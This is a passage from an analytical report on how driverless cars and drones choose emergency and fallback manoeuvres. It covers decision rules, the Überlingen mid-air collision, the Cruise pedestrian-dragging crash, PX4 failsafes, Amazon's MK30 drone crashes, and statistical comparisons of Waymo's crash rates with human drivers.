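The usual remedy is a threshold. If the software treats any risk of killing someone of up to 10 in a million as zero, the flight can go ahead. But a small increase in risk, from 9 to 11 in a million, then takes it from being ignored to outweighing any amount of property damage. Small risks also add up across a fleet. A company that makes 10,000 flights a day, each with a risk of 10 in a million, can expect to kill someone every ten days, even though every flight met the threshold. The company therefore also needs a limit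 on the fleet's total risk.

The threshold should also be a fixed limit, not a minimum difference between two options. Suppose the software treats two options as equally safe if their risks differ by less than 10 in a million, and then chooses the one that does less damage:

| Option | Risk of a death, per million | Property damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $30,000 |
| B | 8 | $20,000 |
| C | 16 | $10,000 |

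The software prefers B to A because it treats their risks as equal and B does less damage. It prefers C to B for the same reason. But it prefers A to C, because C's risk is higher by 16, which is too large a difference to ignore. The software therefore has no best option and could keep switching among the three. With a fixed limit of 10, C fails and A and B pass, so the software chooses B because it does less damage than A.

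#### Eleven million parcels

A weighted sum gives sensible results for a single flight. If a death counts as 10 million points and a minute's delay as one, a one-in-a-million risk of death counts as 10 points, so the flight goes ahead only if it saves more than 10 minutes.

Small gains can add up to outweigh a death. Suppose a company delivers 11 million parcels a year, and a shorter route would bring each one a minute earlier but be certain to kill one person a year. The route gains 11 million points for the time saved and loses 10 million for the death, so the software chooses it. Raising the penalty for a death to a billion points prevents this, but a flight with a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone then loses 1,000 points and must save almost 17 hours to be worthwhile. A weight large enough to rule out the bad trade therefore brings back most of the problem with strict ranking.

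Combining fixed limits with a weighted sum seems better than using either alone. Limits on the risk to people, per flight and across the fleet, can rule out unacceptable plans, and the weighted sum can choose among the rest. If an emergency leaves no option within the limits, the vehicle should choose the option that poses the least risk to people. EVAA could use this scheme or either of the simpler ones, depending on the rules its users load.

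#### A strict ranking in flight

Ancel, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, tested a separate system from NASA's Langley centre on an eight-rotor drone. It ranks three responses:

| Priority | Response | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Land immediately | Navigation failure, or less than 200 s of battery left |
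| 2 | Fly to an assigned landing point | Lost radio link to the pilot |
| 3 | Hover | Less than 50 feet (15 m) from an obstacle |

The system estimates the risk of falling on people by combining the likelihood of losing control with the probable harm on the ground. It takes no action when this risk is low, which provides the threshold that strict ranking needs, and starts either kind of landing when the risk is higher. The team flew the drone 61 times with the system only recording its decisions and 54 times with the system able to take control. The buildings and crowds were virtual, and the software assumed a strong wind that made loss of control likely.

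In one flight, the drone came too close to a building just as it was about to fly over a dense crowd. As designed, the system sent the drone towards its assigned landing point and ignored the lower-ranked building alert. But an aircraft that ignores a building 50 feet away while heading for a landing point may hit the building. The tests did not cover this risk, because a pilot took over soon after each response.

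Later in the same flight, the drone was over an even denser crowd, in a narrow corridor between two buildings, and the system commanded it to land immediately. A controlled descent is safer than a fall, but nothing was wrong with the drone, so flying clear of the crowd would probably have been safer still. The system ranks responses by urgency without checking the consequences of each one.

A second flight exposed another weakness of the ranking, which can't resolve conflicts with systems it doesn't control. As the drone neared a virtual building, its telemetry signal dropped briefly. The autopilot's own failsafe, which was outside the ranking, reacted first and turned the drone towards a landing point. Ancel and colleagues have since begun work on coordinating independent decision-making systems, including detect and avoid.

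### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft equipped with TCAS II were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 was taking 69 people, most of them children, from Moscow to Barcelona. A DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots aboard was carrying freight from Bergamo to Brussels.

A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the radar system's visual collision warning. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach Zurich. The sequence below follows the record of the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator.

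| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 s | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 s | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 s | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 s | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 s | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 s | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not take it in |
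| 8 s | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 s | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet |

The Boeing's pilots obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb, but another pilot replied that the controller was sending them down, and they kept descending. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS. Either source would have kept them apart if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev descended about 1,100 feet, so it would have passed that far below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected. If both crews had responded to TCAS after five seconds and climbed or descended at the standard 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft would have been about 1,500 feet apart.

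The BFU found that the rules on whether to follow the controller or TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual described the controller's instructions as a primary means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. The controller had no display showing what TCAS had ordered. The BFU named his late reaction and the Tupolev crew's continued descent as the immediate causes. It also criticised the Swiss air traffic company for tolerating night shifts with only one controller at work.

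In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had already passed within about 135 m of each other after one captain followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS command to climb. About 100 people were injured.

In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, changed its procedures to state explicitly which instruction takes priority. Pilots must follow a TCAS order even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Controllers must not try to change the path of an aircraft whose crew reports such an order. This priority seems right because the two TCAS units coordinate with each other and update their orders every second, while a controller may be working from older radar data.

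The TCAS version on both aircraft could reverse its orders, but not if the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's height, as they can when both descend together. Version 7.1, which the industry standardised in 2008 and the EU required on existing airliners by December 2015, checks whether each aircraft is following its order and can reverse both orders if one is not. At Überlingen, that could have sent the Boeing up while the Tupolev continued down.

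## What the vehicle does after the manoeuvre

Once the immediate danger has passed, a vehicle that touched nothing and whose systems all work can usually resume its trip. After a collision or a fault, a car can stay where it is, pull over or wait for a person to decide, and a drone can hover, fly home or land. Auto GCAS can hand the aircraft back to its pilot, but a driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so it must make at least the first choice itself.

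### The minimal risk condition

When a trip can't continue, the car should reach a minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that a human driver or an automated system brings about to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss. Typical reasons are a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving software, or conditions that the software wasn't designed for. A car that stops for a pedestrian and then drives on hasn't entered a minimal risk condition.

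Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite the term "minimal risk", the definition only requires risk to be reduced. UN negotiators have replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with the more accurate "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one part of a draft regulation, according to a drafting record from GlobalAutoRegs (2026). But SAE noted, in a comment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the draft still didn't require a report when a car reached the required condition in an unsafe place, and didn't define an unsafe place.

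The danger of stopping in a live lane depends heavily on where the vehicle is. On a fast road, a stationary car relies on the drivers behind it to stop in time. A driver at 110 km/h who reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 104 m to stop. If a bend hides the car until the driver is 80 m away, the driver hits it at 71 km/h. Driving slowly to the hard shoulder with a damaged sensor is probably safer than stopping in the lane there. On a street where traffic moves at 30 km/h, the same driver needs only 17 m, so stopping in the lane is mostly a nuisance.

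Stopping at once on a level crossing may be the worst choice. A train at 120 km/h that brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 560 m to stop. A car that can still crawl at 5 km/h moves 10 m in about seven seconds, which would normally clear the track.

A fire scene is harder because the usual places to stop may be wrong too. The lane may be the fire engine's only way in, and the kerb may be where it has to park. If the car drives on, it may run over a hose. The best move may be to reverse out or follow a firefighter's gestures rather than stop.

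Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, chose its response to faults according to how well the car could still drive. The scheme appears in investigation reports that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator:

| State | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Work until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return to base |
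| 3 | Degraded driving | Pull over to a safe place |
| 4 | Main driving system partly lost | Slow gradually, steering clear of junctions |
| 5 | Main driving system wholly lost | Stop quickly in its lane |

This order is sensible, since a car that drives badly should not travel far. Its weakness is that a car in state 5, the lowest state, cannot choose where to stop. As described, it would stop in its lane even on a level crossing.

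### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

After a collision, a separate part of Cruise's software determined whether the car stayed put or pulled over. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, it made the car pull over while a woman was trapped underneath.

The pedestrian had walked into a crosswalk against the signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there, and its driver later fled. The table combines Koopman's timeline with one by Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired. Times count from when the robotaxi hit her.

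| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the car is 6.6 m from the point of impact |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 s | Abnormal wheel rotation triggers a second stop |
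| 8.8 s | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have stopped short of the woman if its software had commanded braking the instant she landed in its lane, which leaves no time to recognise her. It also concluded that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, which seems inconsistent with its own figures. The robotaxi was then travelling at 17.6 mph, about 23 m from the point of impact. If it had waited one second and then braked at a moderate 5 m/s², it would have stopped in 14 m. The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but it checked those paths only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path.

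#### A false belief about the impact

The software inferred the point of impact from where it had last tracked the woman. By then she was so close to the car and so low that its body hid most of her from the lidar. Only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was in view. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

The car's rule for a frontal impact of this kind was to make an emergency stop and stay where it was. For this side impact, the rule was to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software classified the position as unacceptable and the car set off again after a twentieth of a second.

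Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The fallback followed its rule, and pulling over might have been reasonable if the car had really been struck on the side in an inner lane. Better labelling wouldn't have helped, because after a collision the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. It responded as if it had hit a person, but it was wrong about where the pedestrian was.

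Other evidence contradicted that conclusion. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's motion enough to make a wheel spin. The fault scheme described above registered this as a wheel problem, not a trapped person, and finally stopped the car. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 m).

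If a designer considers dragging a trapped person 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should pull over immediately only when the chance that somebody is underneath is below one in 10,000. Just after the car hits a presumed pedestrian whom it can no longer locate, the chance is far higher, so it should stay put. Koopman similarly proposes, without numbers, that the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone under the car. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

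#### The software change

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 driverless systems. It states that the car would have remained stationary on 2 October with the updated software. It doesn't explain how the new software judges an impact, so outsiders can't tell whether Cruise fixed the general problem or a narrow case of it.

Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet of 950 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover 10 million miles in 15 weeks.

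More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, staff played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Three weeks later, before Cruise filed the recall, California suspended its permit to run driverless cars.

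### What remote assistance can do in the first seconds

Cruise's remote operators, who were contractors in Arizona, connected to the car's video and audio within five seconds of the impact, but the car had started pulling over at 1.83 s. To prevent the pullover, an operator would have had to connect, understand the scene and send a command before the car had been at rest for a tenth of a second.

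A remote operator is therefore useful after a crash only if the car waits. Koopman recommends a brief wait, despite public pressure to keep traffic moving. If connecting takes five seconds and the operator needs another 20 to look around, the wait blocks the road for less than half a minute. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pushed Cruise towards moving so soon. The car also needs a safe default in case the mobile connection fails. After contact with a person, that default should be to stay still.

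If they have time, operators can check the cameras, speak to people at the scene and call an ambulance. They can also keep the car from moving. Eight minutes after the crash, San Francisco's emergency crews used the car's own connection to ask Cruise's operators to do this.

But the operators may misjudge what they see. One recalled seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and hearing the bumps, yet the team first described the crash as a minor collision. Cruise took two hours to raise it to the highest severity level. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, though a bystander did. In Santa Monica, a Waymo agent called 911 after the robotaxi hit the child.

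The job has no common standard. Markey (2026), a US senator who investigated these operations, found that companies vary widely in their policies and the qualifications they require, and urged NHTSA to investigate.

### Blocking fire engines and ambulances

Staying still is a good default after a vehicle hits somebody, but a stationary vehicle can block an ambulance. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. The agency had documented cars that drove straight into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

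The agency called this a functional insufficiency, meaning that a system can work as built and still not be good enough. It rejected the defence that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and said it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear developers' solutions.

The letter named no companies. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) cites local reports that in late May a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked fire engines heading to an apartment fire. Leong (2026), in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, reports that emergency service leaders in San Francisco and Austin told regulators that driverless cars, particularly Waymo's, seemed to be "backsliding" and were freezing on active roads.

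These are serious complaints from people well placed to notice the problem. But NHTSA's letter doesn't include the number of incidents or the mileage, so it's unclear whether the cars were getting worse or there were simply more of them. The letter also doesn't prescribe a technical fix or describe any that developers had already made. Waymo did not immediately respond to Claims Journal's request for comment.

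A robotaxi that may have touched a person should stay still until somebody has checked. If it has touched nobody and a fire engine is approaching, it should clear the way while it still has room, because a remote operator may take too long to work out where it can go.

### Failsafe orders in drones

Drones have a more explicit list of fallbacks, partly because a drone with a failing battery can't wait in the air for advice. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* sets out the order for PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. From mildest to most severe, the main actions are:

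1. Warn the operator.
2. Hold position, by hovering or circling.
3. Return home.
4. Land at the current position.
5. Disarm, which stops the motors immediately.
6. Terminate the flight, which turns off all the controllers and can release a parachute.

Most failsafes first hold the vehicle for a set number of seconds so that the operator can notice and override them. If several failsafes trigger at once, PX4 takes the most severe action. The operator chooses many of the responses in advance.

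| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Low battery | Warn, then return, then land as the charge falls (recommended setting) |
| Lost radio link | Hold, then the chosen action, such as return or land |
| Lost position, in autonomous flight | Return if possible, otherwise land, otherwise just descend |
| Boundary breach | The chosen action, from a warning to termination |

When a drone loses its position, the order of its fallback actions depends on the position information each one requires. Returning home requires the global positions of both the drone and its home. Landing requires only a local estimate of the drone's movement, and a plain descent requires no position at all. The parachute is a last resort, and PX4 disables flight termination by default because triggering it by mistake is dangerous.

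A fixed battery percentage is a crude trigger, because 25% may be plenty near home and too little several kilometres away. PX4 can instead compare the remaining flight time with the time needed to get back. This function needs an estimate of the remaining flight time. If the autopilot measures the battery itself, somebody has to enter the battery's capacity to get that estimate, and the setting is empty by default. Without an estimate, the function never triggers and gives no warning that it is inactive, which leaves the percentage thresholds as the only protection.

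The boundary failsafe acts only after the drone has crossed the line, so PX4's forthcoming version 2.0 adds an inner boundary. For a multirotor, the recommended margin between the two boundaries is at least v²/2a, the same formula as for a car's braking distance. A drone that flies at 15 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s² needs 37.5 m, plus an allowance for wind and position errors.

Choosing the most severe action is predictable, but as with NASA's ranked responses, that action can be wrong for the vehicle's location. If a drone has lost its link and is flying home over a lake when its battery reaches the emergency level, PX4 replaces the return with a landing, and the drone comes down in the water even if the shore is only ten seconds away. An operator who flies over water needs different settings or a planner that chooses where to land.

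### The Amazon MK30 crashes

A drone should stop its motors at the end of a flight, once it is on the ground. On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones stopped theirs in the air at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to The Star's *Amazon removed backup landing sensors before drone crashes* (2025), the first had dropped its package and returned to its pad in light rain when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 m). Four minutes later, the second did the same at 183 feet (56 m). Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 66 m takes 3.7 s and ends at about 130 km/h. Nobody was hurt.

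Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's account of NTSB documents, reports that faulty lidar readings indicated that Amazon's drones had landed, so the software shut down the propellers. A software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain. For one of the crashes, the NTSB gave the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to the loss of power (reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*). As in the Cruise crash, the software followed a reasonable rule in a situation where it didn't apply.

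The same risk had appeared in June 2019, when an experimental passenger aircraft from Aurora Flight Sciences, flying uncrewed, crashed while landing at Manassas. The NTSB found that excessive vibration had activated the ground-sensing system and that the autopilot had slowed the lift rotors while the aircraft was still airborne.

Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, had metal prongs underneath that were pressed in when it touched the ground, but the MK30 has none. UAS Vision's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Prior to Drone Crashes* reports, citing Bloomberg's source, that the MK27's software was originally designed to confirm a landing only when two of three sensors agreed.

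They might well have prevented the crashes, but a majority vote alone doesn't guarantee it. If two of the three sensors were lidars in the same rain, they could outvote the switch. A stricter rule would keep the motors running unless the switch also indicated contact. Under that rule, a jammed switch would leave the propellers turning after a landing, endangering anyone who walked up to the drone. However, the operator would have time to stop them manually, whereas a drone falling from 66 m hits the ground in less than four seconds.

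Amazon paused flights of the drone soon afterwards to change its software, but said the crashes were not the main reason. Flying reported that the pause was meant to deal with dust interfering with the altitude sensors, a problem the company had discovered in the Arizona desert. Deliveries resumed in April 2025. Rain and dust can both give a lidar a false distance, so a second lidar would be a poor backup for the first, whereas a contact switch fails for different reasons.

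## Measuring emergency performance against human drivers

A single crash can expose a fault, but it doesn't show whether driverless cars handle emergencies better than people do. The most direct test is to compare their crash rates, which requires an enormous number of miles for the worst outcomes.

### How many miles it takes

If a fleet causes λ deaths per mile on average, the chance of no deaths in M miles is e^(−λM). This falls to 5% when λM is about 3. If a fleet drives M miles without a death, its death rate is therefore below about 3/M per mile, with 95% confidence.

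*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) gives the US traffic death rate for 2021 as 1.37 per 100 million miles. The table shows how far a fleet must drive to demonstrate a lower rate.

| The fleet's record | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| No deaths | 219 million |
| One death | 346 million |
| Deaths at 80% of the national rate | About 4 billion |

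The last row assumes that the fleet is 20% safer, yet even 4 billion miles of driving would give only a 50% chance of proving it. The national rate is a rough benchmark for robotaxis because it includes motorways and country roads, but it gives the right order of magnitude for the miles needed. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which it considers too few for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths alone.

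Those miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes in each group. A new release might handle a child behind a parked van worse than the last one, and the problem could take a long time to show up in the crash record, so developers need a test they can run before the release.

### Replaying a crash with a different driver

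Counterfactual simulation tests driving software by replaying a real crash with the software in place of one driver. Engineers first reconstruct each road user's movements from the evidence. They then give the software control of one vehicle some seconds before the impact and let the other road users move as they did in reality. If the vehicles still collide, the engineers estimate the risk of serious injury from the speed and angle of the simulated impact.

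Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, reconstructed fatal crashes that occurred in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017 and simulated how Waymo's software would have driven in them. The software replaced either the initiator, whose surprising action began the conflict, or the responder, who had to react to it. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash as the initiator and 82% as the responder.

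These percentages are hard to interpret on their own because the sample includes only cases where the original driver failed to avoid a crash. Substituting almost any other driver, even another ordinary person, would prevent some of the collisions. The sample also leaves out every situation that people handled well and the software might not. For example, replaying human crashes would not have revealed the failure in which a Cruise vehicle dragged a trapped pedestrian.

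Researchers can address the first problem by testing a reference driver in the same crashes. A reference driver is a computer model of an attentive, competent human.

### When the clock starts

Waymo's reference driver is a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), which is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) required new software to do at least as well as NIEON across groups of similar scenarios.

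Reaction time is the hardest part of such a model because many road conflicts have no clear starting point, unlike a laboratory test in which a light comes on. If a van drifts slowly towards the next lane, its first few centimetres of movement give other drivers no reason to react, so measuring from the start of the drift would make every driver look slow.

NIEON's clock starts when another road user does something surprising. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* by Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) shows how software can measure this. A neural network forecasts where each road user will go, and the software compares the forecast with what happens next. In the simplest measure,

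surprise = −log P

where P is the probability that the forecast gave to the observed movement. With natural logarithms, a movement with a probability of 50% scores 0.7 and one with a probability of 1% scores 4.6. Other measures compare an old forecast with a new one and look at how far the expected future has shifted.

The driver's reaction time then depends on how fast the evidence builds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver reacts when the accumulated evidence reaches 1. A pedestrian who steps out in plain view supplies evidence at 2 units per second, so the driver reacts after 0.5 s. With the drifting van, the rate starts at zero and rises by 0.5 units per second every second, so the total after t seconds is 0.25t² and the driver reacts after 2 s. At 50 km/h, the car travels 7 m before the first reaction and 28 m before the second. A fixed reaction time would be too lenient in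 one case or too strict in the other.

Waymo fitted the model to near-crashes in which the drivers were looking at the danger. To choose the manoeuvre, the testers simulate braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keep whichever turns out best. A person has to choose without seeing the result, so NIEON is better than any human in this respect. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge this, and that nobody watches the road all the time.

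### Sixteen conflicts

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) tested Waymo's software and NIEON on the Chandler crashes, placing each in the responder's role. They counted 16 conflicts.

| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The NIEON model reduced the severity of five of its six remaining collisions. The software left 7% of the injury risk, compared with 16% for NIEON.

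The sample is so small that the gap between 75% and 62.5% is only two conflicts, and two equally good drivers could easily differ by that much. With 12 successes in 16 conflicts, the 95% confidence interval for the software's true success rate runs from 48% to 93%. The injury result is more convincing because Waymo's software did better than the model in every simulated event, not just on average.

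All four authors worked for Waymo, which also built the software, the model and the simulation. Waymo's involvement doesn't make the result wrong, but outsiders can't repeat the study without the software. Kusano and colleagues had already cited NIEON's 84% figure in 2022, so the study is older than its publication date suggests, and the tested software is probably at least four years old.

Another limitation is that NIEON is designed to start from the situation the tested car's earlier driving created, including its speed and lane position. If the car approached slowly, the model benefits too. A car that approached recklessly can pass the test by escaping no worse than the model does from the same bad position. The company's comparison for the Santa Monica crash has the same limitation.

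### ReD, the 2026 model

In June 2026 Waymo announced a successor called ReD, for Reference Driver. NIEON mainly models when a person reacts, whereas ReD also models what the person does and how they correct it as the situation changes. The research behind it, a collaboration with TU Delft in the Netherlands, appeared in *Nature Communications*. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, built it on a theory from neuroscience in which people act so as to keep surprise low. In each time step, the model goes through four stages:

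1. It takes in how large the other vehicle appears and how fast that size is growing. Growth below a threshold goes unnoticed, as it does for people.
2. It updates its beliefs, which are a set of possible paths for the other vehicle. Paths that obey the traffic rules get more weight until the other driver starts breaking them.
3. It scores how badly its current plan fits those paths and adds the score to a running total of surprise.
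4. If the total reaches a threshold, it samples new plans that combine braking, steering and accelerating, and picks the best. Otherwise, it extends the old plan.

The scoring penalises collisions, lost speed, leaving the lane, harsh control movements and small safety margins. The model also includes a 0.2 s delay for moving a foot between the pedals.

In one simulated run, two cars were travelling at 15 m/s with a gap of 1.5 s when the one in front braked. The model took 0.6 s to perceive the braking and another 0.6 s to accumulate enough surprise to change its plan. Including the time for the foot movement, the following car began to slow down 1.4 s after the one in front.

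#### How well it matches people

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit two sets of human data. The first combined published brake response times with braking strengths recorded on real roads in the US and Africa. The second came from a driving simulator in Leeds, where an oncoming car swerved towards the participant's lane. They then tested the model, with the same settings, on a simulator study from Guelph, Canada, in which a car turned right into the participant's path without giving way.

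This last test matters most because no one had tuned the model for it. The model's median response times were mostly within 0.2 s of those of the 26 people in each version of the scenario. Like the people, the model usually avoided a car that had first stopped at the line and often hit one that had not.

The model matched human drivers less closely in other respects. When the oncoming car in the Leeds scenario only partly entered the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did. Its response times also varied less than theirs, since it represents one driver rather than a population. In Guelph, about a tenth of the participants hit the car that didn't stop without visibly reacting, perhaps because they were distracted, and the model doesn't represent distraction.

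Schumann and colleagues also removed parts of the model one at a time. Without the gradual accumulation of surprise, the model reacted much sooner than people and avoided every collision with the car that didn't stop. Some of the human-like parts therefore serve to reproduce human failure. In the Leeds scenario where the oncoming car headed straight for the participant, most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. Its crash rate fell to 52% when the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans.

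This means ReD describes people more accurately, but it isn't necessarily a better standard for passing a robotaxi. A robotaxi that only has to match ReD could crash in most runs of that scenario and still pass, whereas NIEON always uses the best of three manoeuvres. But faster reactions aren't always better, because a car that swerves early may hit an oncoming driver who returns to the proper lane.

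Each of the three tests involved one other vehicle that did not respond to the model's actions. None involved a pedestrian, so they don't show how well ReD predicts a driver's reaction to a child running into the road. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, which should allow other researchers to test this.

Waymo says ReD can also represent a driver who slows down before a conflict begins. That could fill the gap left by NIEON's inherited behaviour, but the tests against human data all began with another driver's surprising move.

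### Crash rates on the road

Crash records show what happened on the road, including in scenarios that nobody thought to simulate. Waymo compares its driverless crashes with those of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways. The comparison gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. The table covers the 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

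| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals here account for random variation in Waymo's count and treat the human rate as exact. They don't cover errors in the comparison, which are the larger concern.

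Unreported crashes could cause one such error. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo counts a crash as causing serious injury only if a police report confirms the severity, and lists the severity as unknown if the report hasn't arrived. Only three cases are confirmed, so a few missing reports would matter, although even ten crashes would be 83% below the expected number.

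Empty robotaxis are another problem, since they have no occupants to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal reports on driverless cars from several companies and found that about half of the crashed cars were empty. Among crashes serious enough to compare, 28% of those with driverless cars involved an injury, against 66% of those with human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and the airbag figures show a reduction similar to the one in injuries. This is good support for the overall result, but it doesn't show how much empty cars lower the injury figures.

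The human group also includes drunk, speeding and distracted drivers. It is the right group for judging whether replacing today's drivers would reduce crashes, but a careful driver would be harder to beat. Waymo can't compare its cars with careful drivers because nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

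#### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used the companies' crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

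The rate was 68% lower, with an interval of roughly 60% to 76% if calculated as in the table above. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. By city, there were 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

The IIHS analysis is independent, but the data came from the companies. Only Waymo volunteered its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for its rivals. The written crash accounts can also be incomplete. When Jang used a language model to classify similar reports, it rated 18% of crashes with a deployed airbag as too minor to report because the accounts never mentioned the airbag. IIHS coded its reports by hand and may have missed fewer crashes. Even if it had missed as many as it found, Waymo's crash rate would still be lower than human drivers', by 37%.

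IIHS considers the federal reporting system inadequate for monitoring a much larger fleet. IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records, and they say reading every account by hand is unsustainable.

Insurance claims provide another check, because they don't depend on police reports. A study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than among human drivers overall, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent either.

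### Fewer conflicts or better escapes

A low crash rate can come from entering few conflicts, which Scanlon and colleagues call conflict avoidance, or from escaping most of them, which they call collision avoidance. A test of one can be misleading about the other.

A test that starts after a conflict has begun can favour the car that crashes more. Suppose one car enters 100 conflicts and avoids a crash in 90 of them, while a more cautious car enters only 20 and avoids a crash in 15. The cautious car has five crashes instead of ten, but its success rate is 75% rather than 90% because slowing down early has removed the easy cases and left the hard ones.

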